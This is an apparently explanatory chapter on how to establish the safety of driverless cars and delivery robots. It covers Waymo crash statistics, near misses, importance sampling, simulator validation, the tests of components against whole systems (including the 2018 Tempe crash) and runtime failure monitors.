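In January 2025, a Tesla reportedly travelling at about 98 miles an hour hit several vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to the law firm page *Waymo Crash Data*. One person died. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, according to a copy of Waymo's federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Understanding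 AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports that another car then hit the motorcycle and the motorcyclist died.

These accounts suggest that other drivers caused both crashes, but the deaths still count here because the US rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With two fatalities, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 578 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 fatalities per 100 million miles, about twice the US rate.

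The US rate is also a poor match for Waymo's roads because it includes rural roads and motorways, whereas Waymo's comparisons cover only surface streets in cities with little snow. A closer benchmark comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four urban areas, excluding motorways, or 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. A fleet with two fatal crashes would need about 286 million miles to show a lower rate than this, slightly more than Waymo has.

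The benchmark is higher partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, it counts two vehicles. A driverless fleet normally contributes one vehicle to a crash, so a rate per vehicle is the fairer comparison. Waymo illustrates the difference with national figures for 2022, when there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

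Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare fatalities statistically. The relevant mileage may be even smaller if miles driven with older software are not valid evidence about the current version. Nearly a fifth of the total was driven from April to June 2026, since Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through the end of March.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare their rates. The table gives Waymo's up to June 2026 alongside its benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

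| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The published percentages imply that the top row reflects only about 3 Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the upper end, the reduction would be about 85% if the benchmark is right.

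The reduction varies by type of crash and is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes than for crashes with other vehicles at junctions. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. A car that brakes or stops unexpectedly would do harm through crashes of this type. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that the cars' mistakes were nearly always due to too much caution, as when one stopped on a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

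Waymo builds its human crash benchmarks from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes how they matched vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. For injuries, it also corrects for the 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

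### The Insurance Institute's study

Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road safety regulator, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To make the two records comparable, Teoh and colleagues removed minor incidents from the companies' reports rather than adding estimated unreported crashes to the human total.

The researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded 239 because the incident was not on a public road, was not really a crash, or happened while a person was driving, and two more because the descriptions were unusable. For each of the remaining 736, they ignored damage to expensive sensors and judged from the written account whether a reasonable person would have told the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases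 by discussion. They classed 159 incidents as certainly or possibly reportable, of which 64 involved a Waymo without a human driver.

Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the table gives no rate for the other companies. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals calculated from the number of crashes.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
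| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 (1.01 to 2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 (0.43 to 2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 (0.44 to 13.0) | 3.48 |
| All | 64 | 1.28 (0.99 to 1.64) | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate over about 50 million miles. Waymo drove relatively more in San Francisco than humans did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the reduction to 67%. The Austin result is based on two crashes, too few to support a conclusion in either direction. Among the other three cities, Waymo's rate was closest to the human rate in San Francisco, but the human benchmark there is uncertain because the official estimate of human mileage rose by more than a quarter between 2023 and 2024. Teoh and colleagues suspect the increase may reflect a data error or a change in reporting.

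For some types of crash, there are too few data to tell whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers. The cars were in three reportable crashes with cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but the 40% reduction in being hit from behind could be due to chance.

Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by lighting, so their study can't determine whether Waymo's cars are less safe at night. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 26 (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If Waymo's cars drove 41% of their miles in the dark, their crash rate was the same in the dark and in the light. If they drove only 20% in the dark, the rate was 2.6 crashes per million miles in the dark and 0.95 in the light. An owner who wants to make a claim about safety in the dark therefore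 needs to ask for the miles driven in the dark, which human benchmarks usually lack too.

Deciding from a short written account whether an incident was reportable is subjective. Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in 68% of the incidents they judged reportable, but also in 16% of those they judged not reportable. If 16% of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they judged not reportable were in fact reportable, Waymo would have about 113 reportable crashes, or 2.3 per million miles, which would still be 44% below the human rate.

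### How far the result depends on the benchmark

The two sources' figures differ most for human drivers in San Francisco. This table compares injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's figures run to June 2026 and the institute's cover 2021 to 2024.

| Area | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | The same without the 32% correction | Institute's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
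| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, the figures still differ by more than a factor of three after the correction. The institute's area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. This weighting matches Waymo's exposure better, but it makes the result depend on a statistical adjustment.

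Waymo's injury rate is 47% to 63% lower than even the lowest benchmark in each row. This comparison is biased against Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. The direction of the difference is therefore much more certain than its size.

Critics also point out that many of the cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the institute's crashes, 31 had nobody on board. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Its airbag rates are as far below the human benchmark as its injury rates, so empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction.

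Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of replacing existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either all drivers or only sober, attentive ones. The data support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than the current mix of drivers, but not the claim that they match a careful driver.

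Finally, the institute judged the crashes independently, but its study uses mileage from Waymo. An error in that mileage would affect both comparisons.

### Near misses as stand-ins for crashes

Crash counts leave out some dangerous behaviour. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports that the US regulator opened another investigation after footage showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus that was unloading children. Near misses are more frequent than crashes, so a tester who could use them as evidence instead of crashes would need fewer miles.

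A common measure is time to collision, the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the delivery robot approaches a standing person at 1.5 m/s and is 1.2 metres away, the time to collision is 0.8 seconds. The manufacturer might count anything below 1 second as a near miss. The collision rate is then

collisions per trip = near misses per trip × share of near misses that end in a collision,

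provided that every collision passes through a near miss and a trip has at most one.

Suppose 6% of trips have a near miss. The system then meets the limit of 1 collision in 1,000 trips only if at most 1 near miss in 60 ends in a collision. By the zero-failure formula, the manufacturer needs 179 near misses without a collision to show this, and collecting them takes about 2,980 trips. Testing the collision limit directly would take about as many.

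Counting near misses reduces the testing needed only if the share that end in collisions is known in advance. If earlier evidence established that at most 1 near miss in 100 ends in a collision, a single day of testing would be enough. With 12 near misses in 200 trips, the 95% upper bound on the near-miss rate is just under 10%, which puts the collision rate below 1 in 1,000.

The share of failures that are severe may differ from one system to another. Waymo's figures allow a check, using injury crashes to predict serious ones. In Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, about 5.7% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death, compared with about 3 in 183, or 1.6%, for Waymo's own cars. Applying the human share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about 10 serious ones. That overestimates the danger for Waymo, but the same method could underestimate it for a different system.

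A software update can change the share of near misses that become collisions. If the updated robot passes people at 20 centimetres instead of 40 but controls its path more precisely, near misses may increase while collisions do not. Near-miss counts can also understate the risk, which is worse. If the robot calculates time to collision from its own list of detected objects, it records no near miss with a person it fails to detect, although that person is in the most danger.

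To justify a near-miss measure, the manufacturer should record distances with sensors that do not depend on the robot's detector, such as fixed cameras in the corridors. It can then compare near misses with collisions across several buildings and software versions, and use the relation to predict the collision rate of a version left out of the comparison. Until such predictions succeed, near misses can help find problems but do not support a bound on collisions.

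### Simulating rare cases more often

Importance sampling is an older statistical method that tests rare, dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the excess. As in the formula for the operational profile, let p(x) be the probability of situation x in use and F(x) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if not. The tester draws n situations from a different distribution q, which favours dangerous ones, and computes

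estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Each situation has a weight p/q, where p is its probability in use and q is its probability in the test. If a situation is 500 times as likely in the test as in use, each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure. On average the estimated failure rate equals the true rate, because the q in the weight cancels the q in the sampling. This holds only if q is above zero for every situation in which the system can fail.

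Suppose somebody steps out of a lift directly in front of the delivery robot on 1 trip in 1,000. The manufacturer simulates 2,000 trips, half of them with such a person:

| Kind of trip | Share in use | Share in the test | Weight | Simulated trips | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 1,000 | 0 |

The estimate is (100 × 0.002)/2,000, or 1 collision in 10,000 trips. Simulating trips at their natural frequency would take about a million runs to produce 100 collisions.

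That comparison makes the method look better than it is. The estimate in effect assumes that ordinary trips never end in a collision. But 1,000 ordinary runs without one show only that the collision rate on such trips is at most 0.3%, which is thirty times the estimated total rate. The tester needs many more ordinary runs or a separate reason to consider ordinary trips harmless, for example that nobody came within three metres of the robot.

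The result also depends on p. If people step out on 1 trip in 300, the true collision rate is more than three times the estimate, and no number of simulated runs would reveal the mistake. The manufacturer has to measure that frequency in the building.

The best-known application to driverless cars is a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at moments when these could cause a crash, and weighted the results by how often such manoeuvres occur in ordinary traffic. To make this training feasible, they removed the long stretches of driving in which nothing dangerous could happen. They also drove a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. They reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.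 The method gives a precise estimate sooner, but that estimate can still be wrong if the model of how people drive is wrong.

### Checking the simulator against reality

Importance sampling gives the failure rate in the simulator. A tester who wants the rate in the building has to compare simulated and real runs from the same starting conditions. One way to use such pairs is

corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result),

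where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The simulated rate comes from many runs and the average from the pairs.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated trips. The manufacturer also repeats 200 trips in both settings, and 88% succeed in the building and 91% in simulation. The corrected rate is 89%. How much the simulator helps depends on how often the pairs disagree:

- If the outcomes differ in 18 of the 200 pairs, the standard error is about 2.1 points. The 200 real trips alone would give 2.3, so the simulator adds almost nothing.
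- If they differ in only 6 pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and the manufacturer would need over 700 real trips to match it.

A similar average success rate in simulated and real runs is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate, because the simulated failures may come from different starting conditions than the real ones. A difference in averages can also mislead if real and simulated runs have different time limits, as they did on the mug task in the Toyota study.

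If collisions occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, two hundred random pairs will almost certainly contain none, so they can't validate the simulator on the failures that matter most. The manufacturer can instead stage the dangerous case, for example by moving a padded dummy out of a lift in front of the real robot 100 times, and compare the result with the simulated collision rate of 10%. Ten real collisions would be consistent with a true rate from 5% to 18%. The manufacturer should also compare braking distances, sensor delays and missed detections, because two errors can cancel out in the collision rate at one speed but not at another.

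It is harder to check how other people would have reacted. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These figures depend on models of what the other driver would have done next. Thubron describes a collision in January 2026 in which a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before hitting a child who had run out from behind a parked car. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. Investigators can check the car's actual impact speed against its recordings, but the accuracy of the 14 mph estimate depends on the model of the human driver.

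## Whether tests of the parts establish the reliability of the whole

The reliability of whole trips cannot be calculated from tests of single frames and decisions alone, because those tests do not measure how errors combine. Their advantage is that they produce data faster than tests of whole trips. The delivery fleet makes 120,000 decisions in a single day but takes 15 days to make 3,000 trips.

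### From decisions to trips

Suppose each of the robot's 600 decisions has a 0.1% chance of failure. If failures are independent, the share of trips with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁶⁰⁰ = 45%.

For only 1 trip in 1,000 to include a failure, the failure rate would have to be about 1.7 per million decisions. The manufacturer's action claim allows 1 failure in 10,000 decisions, which would mean a failure on 5.8% of trips. Showing a rate of 1.7 per million with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million independent decisions without a failure, the number made in 2,995 trips. Testing decisions therefore saves effort only if they can be collected with less work than running the trips, for example by replaying obstacle lists.

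Failures are rarely independent, however. Whatever the correlation between them,

share of trips with a failure = 600 · p / m,

where p is the failure rate per decision and m is the average number of failures on the trips that have any. With p at 0.1%, the result depends heavily on m:

| Pattern of failures | m | Trips with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same trip | 1 | 60% |
| Independent | 1.33 | 45% |
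| One run of 50 on each affected trip | 50 | 1.2% |
| Every decision on an affected trip | 600 | 0.1% |

The same rate per decision is thus compatible with trip rates that differ by a factor of 600. To estimate m, the tester has to record which decisions belong to the same trip.

Recovery matters as much as correlation. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 takes the robot too close to a wall. Each decision after that has a 50% chance of returning it to a safe course and a 1% chance of causing a collision. The robot therefore has a 1/51 chance of colliding before it recovers, and about 0.11% of trips end in a collision. If the chance of returning falls to 10% per decision, the chance of colliding first rises to 1/11 and 0.53% of trips end in a collision, even though the rate of first errors is the same. As with dropped parcels, the manufacturer can measure recovery by starting extra runs close to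 the wall.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulation. A car had to get past two moving obstacles, using safety margins around their predicted paths. The obstacles moved differently from those in the calibration data, so some margins were too small. The car often collided when it planned once and followed that plan. It collided less often when it replanned at every time step, even where the margins still failed to contain the obstacles' paths.

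### How the planner changes the detector's error rate

The formula for trips also assumes that p stays the same when the parts work together, but closed-loop distribution shift can change it. Suppose the robot's detector misses a person in 0.5% of encounters when the robot is in the middle of a corridor and in 5% when it is close to the wall, where door frames hide part of the body. If staff recorded the test images from the middle, the measured rate is 0.5%. If the robot's planner keeps it close to the wall in 40% of encounters, the rate in use is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5%, or 2.3%.

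Collecting new images along the robot's own route does not fully solve the problem. The manufacturer might use these images to calculate a safety margin around each detected object. The planner would then route the robot farther from objects, so its camera would record them from new positions. The margin would be correct for the old route, but not necessarily for the new one.

### Perceive with Confidence

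Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, break this circle by choosing a margin that works from every position the planner can use. The route then no longer affects whether the margin is valid. Their method works as follows:

1. They simulated 400 rooms of 8 by 8 metres and placed one to five chairs at random in each, using computer models of real furniture.
2. In each room, they ran an existing detector from 2,000 positions. The detector draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs.
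3. They gave each room a score, the smallest margin that makes the enlarged boxes cover all visible chairs from every position. A single bad viewpoint can therefore determine the score.
4. Using split conformal prediction on the 400 scores, they obtained a margin of 0.75 metres. With 99% confidence in the calibration set, this margin is large enough in at least 85% of new rooms.
5. In use, the robot enlarges every box by the margin. It treats a place as occupied only if all its sets of boxes so far have covered that place. If the margin is large enough for the room, every set covers the visible chairs, so the robot can safely discard the excess as it moves.
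6. The planner enters only space that it knows to be free, and avoids any state from which a collision would be inevitable.

For comparison, Dixit and colleagues also calibrated a margin in the ordinary way, with an error rate averaged over rooms and positions. That margin was only 0.05 metres. They then tested both methods in 100 new rooms. They counted a misdetection if the planner ever treated part of a chair as free space. In an appendix, they repeated the test after giving the planner ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal:

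| Calibration | Weight on distance to goal | Rooms with a misdetection | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position in each room | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position in each room | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The averaged margin permits errors at 15% of positions, and the robot passes through many positions. If errors at different positions were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 56% over just five positions. The chance of an error accumulates in the same way over the 600 decisions of a delivery trip.

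Changing the planner's weight while keeping the same detector and averaged margin cut collisions from 14% to 2%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance in 100 rooms. Misdetections rose from 54% to 64%. Dixit and colleagues stress this rise, but it could be chance. A tester who knew only the detector's results could not have predicted the drop in collisions.

They also tested a four-legged robot in a real room with 30 arrangements of chairs. The robot avoided collisions in 27 of them with the worst-position margin and in half of them with the averaged margin. The 95% confidence interval for 27 out of 30 is about 73% to 98%, so the result is consistent with the guaranteed 85% but does not establish it. The guarantee did not strictly apply to this test, because the calibration took place in simulation and most of the calibration rooms had fewer chairs than the four to eight used here.

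Large margins restrict where the robot can go. In the real room, a passage 1.8 metres wide left it about 0.4 metres of usable space. Better detection reduces the margin, but the developer has to divide the data between training and calibration. When 400 simulated rooms were split evenly between the two, the margin was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of tests. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in only 76% of tests.

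### What the guarantee assumes

The 85% depends on several conditions that the calibration does not test:

- Obstacles stand still.
- New rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms.
- The robot knows its own position and speed.
- The planner has a correct model of how the robot moves, and keeps the robot in known free space even when objects are hidden from view.
- The 2,000 positions adequately represent all the places where the robot can be. The planner uses the same positions, but the robot also passes between them.

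The method also depends on the detector outputting boxes to enlarge. If the detector misses a chair, the margin has to be large enough for a neighbouring box to cover it. If the room contains only that chair and the detector outputs no box, the method cannot cover the chair with any margin.

For the delivery robot, the first condition is the hardest to meet. People in a corridor move, and they also react to the robot.

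### People and vehicles that react

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, studied vehicles that predict each other's paths and avoid each other. When one vehicle adds a safety margin around its predictions, it drives differently, the others respond, and the calibration data no longer represent their behaviour. Binny and Dixit therefore recalibrated in rounds. In each round, they let the vehicle drive with the current margin, recorded 250 encounters, calculated a new margin and moved most of the way towards it. They stopped when the margin hardly changed, which took four rounds in their simulations. In one version, they also retrained the path predictor in each round.

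The table compares these methods with a single calibration on 1,000 encounters. The permitted error rate was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three. Success means the vehicle reached its goal in time without a collision.

| Test by Binny and Dixit | Calibration | Predictions outside the margin | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | None | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two vehicles | Once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
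| Two vehicles | Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three vehicles | Once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles | Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the margins much too wide with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and much too narrow with three. A developer therefore cannot correct for the reaction just by widening the margin slightly. But even when 40.4% of predictions fell outside the margin, only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision, so judging the danger by the prediction errors would greatly overestimate it.

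Repeating the calibration gives a guarantee only once the margin and the other vehicles' behaviour have settled, and they may never settle. With three vehicles and no retraining, the error rate was still slightly above the permitted 10%, and the margin began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued beyond four rounds.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee in every round. They start with a margin so wide that it is certainly safe, and then allow for the effect of each change of plan:

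new margin = margin needed under the old plan + β · (change in the plan).

Here β limits how far other people's paths can shift for a given change in the robot's plan. Because the new plan itself depends on the new margin, they also use a simpler rule. If r is the current margin and q the margin that the latest data require, and q is smaller than r, the next margin is

(q + κ · r) / (1 + κ),

where κ combines β with the sensitivity of the plan to the margin. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a margin of 2 metres, the recorded encounters require only 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.5. The next margin is (0.8 + 1) / 1.5, or 1.2 metres. Going straight to 0.8 metres could be unsafe, because people may behave differently when the robot passes closer to them.

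In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian, this method met its target of containing the pedestrian's path in 90% of runs, while its margin shrank to about 0.78 metres. A margin of about 0.54 metres, calibrated only once, contained the path in almost no runs. In a second simulation, with drones that had learned to avoid each other, none of the methods led to collisions. The harm from the shift therefore depends on which other agents are present.

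The guarantee requires a valid β. A developer can derive β for simulated pedestrians from the equations that govern their motion, but the manufacturer would have to estimate it from observations for people in an office. One person who reacts more strongly than the estimate allows can invalidate the margin.

### The crash in Tempe

Some failures arise because one component uses another's output in a way that neither component's tests cover. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. She was the pedestrian whose changing classification Volk and colleagues cite. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the sequence of events in its 2019 final report.

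The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in less than 30 metres, so the detection itself was early enough for the car to stop.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object or predicted that she was moving along the neighbouring lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

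The software determined that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent braking for false alarms. When the delay ended, a crash was unavoidable, and in that case the software was designed to slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. Full braking from the start of the delay could have reduced the impact speed to below 20. Uber had also switched off the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

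The Board named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber's management of safety. The software's part in the crash still shows what separate tests can miss. The software would have passed a test of detection, because it detected the pedestrian early. A test of braking that supplied a correct predicted path would not have exposed that the software lost the pedestrian's earlier positions. In a test of false alarms, the one-second delay might even have looked like an improvement.

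A tester can look for such faults in the delivery robot by giving each component the errors that the previous component actually makes. For example, the tester can replay a person's approach while the label switches between "person" and "coat stand" every half second, and check whether the robot still slows down in time. The manufacturer's claim about the robot's actions doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a correct list of obstacles.

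### When the next component compensates

The same error can be harmful or harmless depending on the next component. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, express this as

P(bad outcome) = Σ P(bad outcome | e) · P(e),

where e is the size of the first component's error. In some cases they also divide the sum by type of situation. Suppose the delivery robot's detector is well calibrated in 90% of encounters and badly calibrated in 10%. One policy passes too close to people in 1% of the good cases and 30% of the bad ones, or 3.9% overall. Another averages the confidence over several frames and passes too close in 2% and 5%, or 2.3% overall. The second policy is better with this detector, although it would be worse with one that was always well calibrated.

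Deglurkar and colleagues studied a Boeing system that looks for vehicles on a runway before an aircraft lands. A detector marks possible vehicles in each camera image and gives each a confidence score, and a tracker determines which are real. As the detector's calibration worsened, performance fell sharply for a simple tracker that used the scores from one image at a time. It fell much less for two trackers that used the mean and spread of recent scores.

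Reporting uncertainty did not always help. A tracker that ignored the reported confidence missed 21.7% of objects, compared with 28.6% for the simple tracker and 20.4% for the better of the other two. The tracker that ignored confidence also kept its miss rate within the chosen limit over the widest range of image brightness.

A second system, which plans a car's path around other traffic, gave a similar result. Deglurkar and colleagues combined one planner with two measures of the uncertainty in its predictions. The measure that led to better driving overall also brought the car closer to other vehicles. A developer would have had to decide which outcome mattered more before choosing between the measures.

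The formula needs P(bad outcome | e), which the tester can measure only by running the later components on realistic errors. If the developer replaces the tracker, the tester has to measure that probability again. The study also treats each run as open-loop, so it omits errors that arise because the system's actions change what it sees next.

### The case for counting only whole-system tests

These results give a strong reason to trust only tests of the complete system. In Dixit and colleagues' study, a margin that was correct on average over positions led to misdetections in more than half of the rooms. In Tempe, early detection did not prevent the crash. In the runway system, using the detector's confidence badly was worse than ignoring it. A whole-system test includes all such interactions between parts, including those nobody anticipated.

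Testing the whole system cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, however, as Kalra and Paddock showed for cars. If the owner also wanted evidence of at most one serious injury per million trips, the delivery fleet would have to run for 41 years without a serious injury.

Whole-system results can also become outdated after a small change. Changing one weight in a planner altered the collision rate by a factor of seven, so trips from before such a change are weak evidence of the robot's reliability afterwards. Accepting only whole-trip results is therefore workable for the collision limit and for a robot that rarely changes, but it would leave the rarest and worst failures without any useful evidence.

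### The case for evidence about the parts

Evidence about components can support a claim about trips if both are in the same unit. For perception and planning,

P(collision) ≤ P(perception breaks its promise) + P(collision although perception keeps it),

with every probability per trip. The inequality holds however the failures are correlated. Engineers call this kind of arrangement an assume–guarantee contract, and Deglurkar and colleagues use it to derive requirements for one component from the requirements for the whole system.

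A guarantee about perception is useful only if it covers a whole trip. Missing a person in at most 1 frame in 200 is not enough, because that rate does not limit how many trips contain a dangerous run of misses. A suitable guarantee would be that the robot's map includes every person within three metres throughout the trip, except for gaps of at most five frames. The guarantee must hold on any route the planner might choose, and the planner must be safe with every list of detections the guarantee allows, including one whose labels change.

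This approach increases the number of trials. If the manufacturer allows each of the two terms half of the owner's limit, each must be at most 1 in 2,000. For 95% confidence in the sum, the manufacturer needs 97.5% confidence in each. That takes 7,376 trials without a failure for each component, compared with 2,995 whole trips. The approach saves effort only if the component trials are easier to run, as with replayed lists, or if one of the terms can be removed by other means. For example, a speed limit low enough for the robot to stop within the distance its bumper can absorb would make many perception errors harmless.

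For rare failures, there is no practical alternative to evidence about the parts. The results in this section are reasons not to rely on the usual form of that evidence, an average rate per frame or decision, but they are not reasons to stop testing parts.

### Guarantees that span several levels

A third approach is to calibrate on complete environments or episodes, so that one statistical guarantee covers several levels. KnowNo does this for a sequence of choices, and *Perceive With Confidence* does it for perception and planning. In the inequality, the calibration limits the first term to 15% of rooms, and the assumption of a safe planner sets the second to zero. In simulation, the guarantee held when the planner's weight changed, the test that averaged calibration failed.

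Bounding a rare failure rate takes many calibration rooms. After 100 rooms without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is still 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1 room in 1,000 will have a collision would take at least 2,995 calibration rooms, the same as the number of labelled tasks KnowNo would need for an equivalent guarantee. Simulated rooms are cheaper than real trips, but the developer would have to show that the simulated detector fails as often as the real one and in the same ways.

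A buyer can also misread the unit of a guarantee. A guarantee for 85% of rooms doesn't cover the other 15%, where the robot might hit the same chair on every trip. If the manufacturer calibrated on many buildings, the guarantee gives the chance that the robot works reliably in a randomly chosen building, and the office owner's only building could be one where it doesn't. For a claim about the owner's building, each calibration case should be a trip in that building, with the furniture, light and people found there.

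The guarantee would not have covered the situation in Tempe, because it assumes that obstacles stand still. The methods for people and vehicles that react to the system relax that assumption, but the evidence for them so far comes from simulations with permitted error rates of 10% or 15%. Such a method could give the delivery robot a sound margin around people, but the manufacturer would still need the 3,000 whole trips to show that collisions are as rare as the owner demands.

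## Testing the monitors that watch for failure

A monitor watches the system in operation and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. After an alarm, the robot can stop, ask a person for help or hand control to a simpler controller. A monitor can therefore make a robot acceptable when its failure rate would otherwise be too high. But monitors miss failures and raise false alarms, so the manufacturer then needs evidence about the monitor too.

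### What each kind of monitor detects and misses

Some monitors check for unfamiliar input by comparing the robot's sensor data with recordings of successful runs, and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. They miss failures in familiar surroundings and raise false alarms when the robot copes with something new. Agia tested three such monitors in simulation on a task in which two robots close a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three monitors raised an alarm in every successful run.

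Agia's own monitor, STAC, checks whether successive actions are consistent. Policies that output chunks of actions usually carry out only the first few before planning again, so successive chunks overlap in time. If the delivery robot plans to pass a person on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, it may hit them. STAC works as follows:

1. At each planning step, it samples many chunks from the policy. A single sample would not be enough, because a sound policy may also pick left or right at random.
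2. It measures how far the new samples differ from the previous ones over the period that both cover.
3. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Agia sets the threshold so that about 95% of successful calibration runs stay below it.

A robot that drives steadily to the wrong door has consistent plans, so STAC misses this failure. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught 44% of them. Agia therefore added a vision-language model that judges from a video of the run whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two monitors caught 93%.

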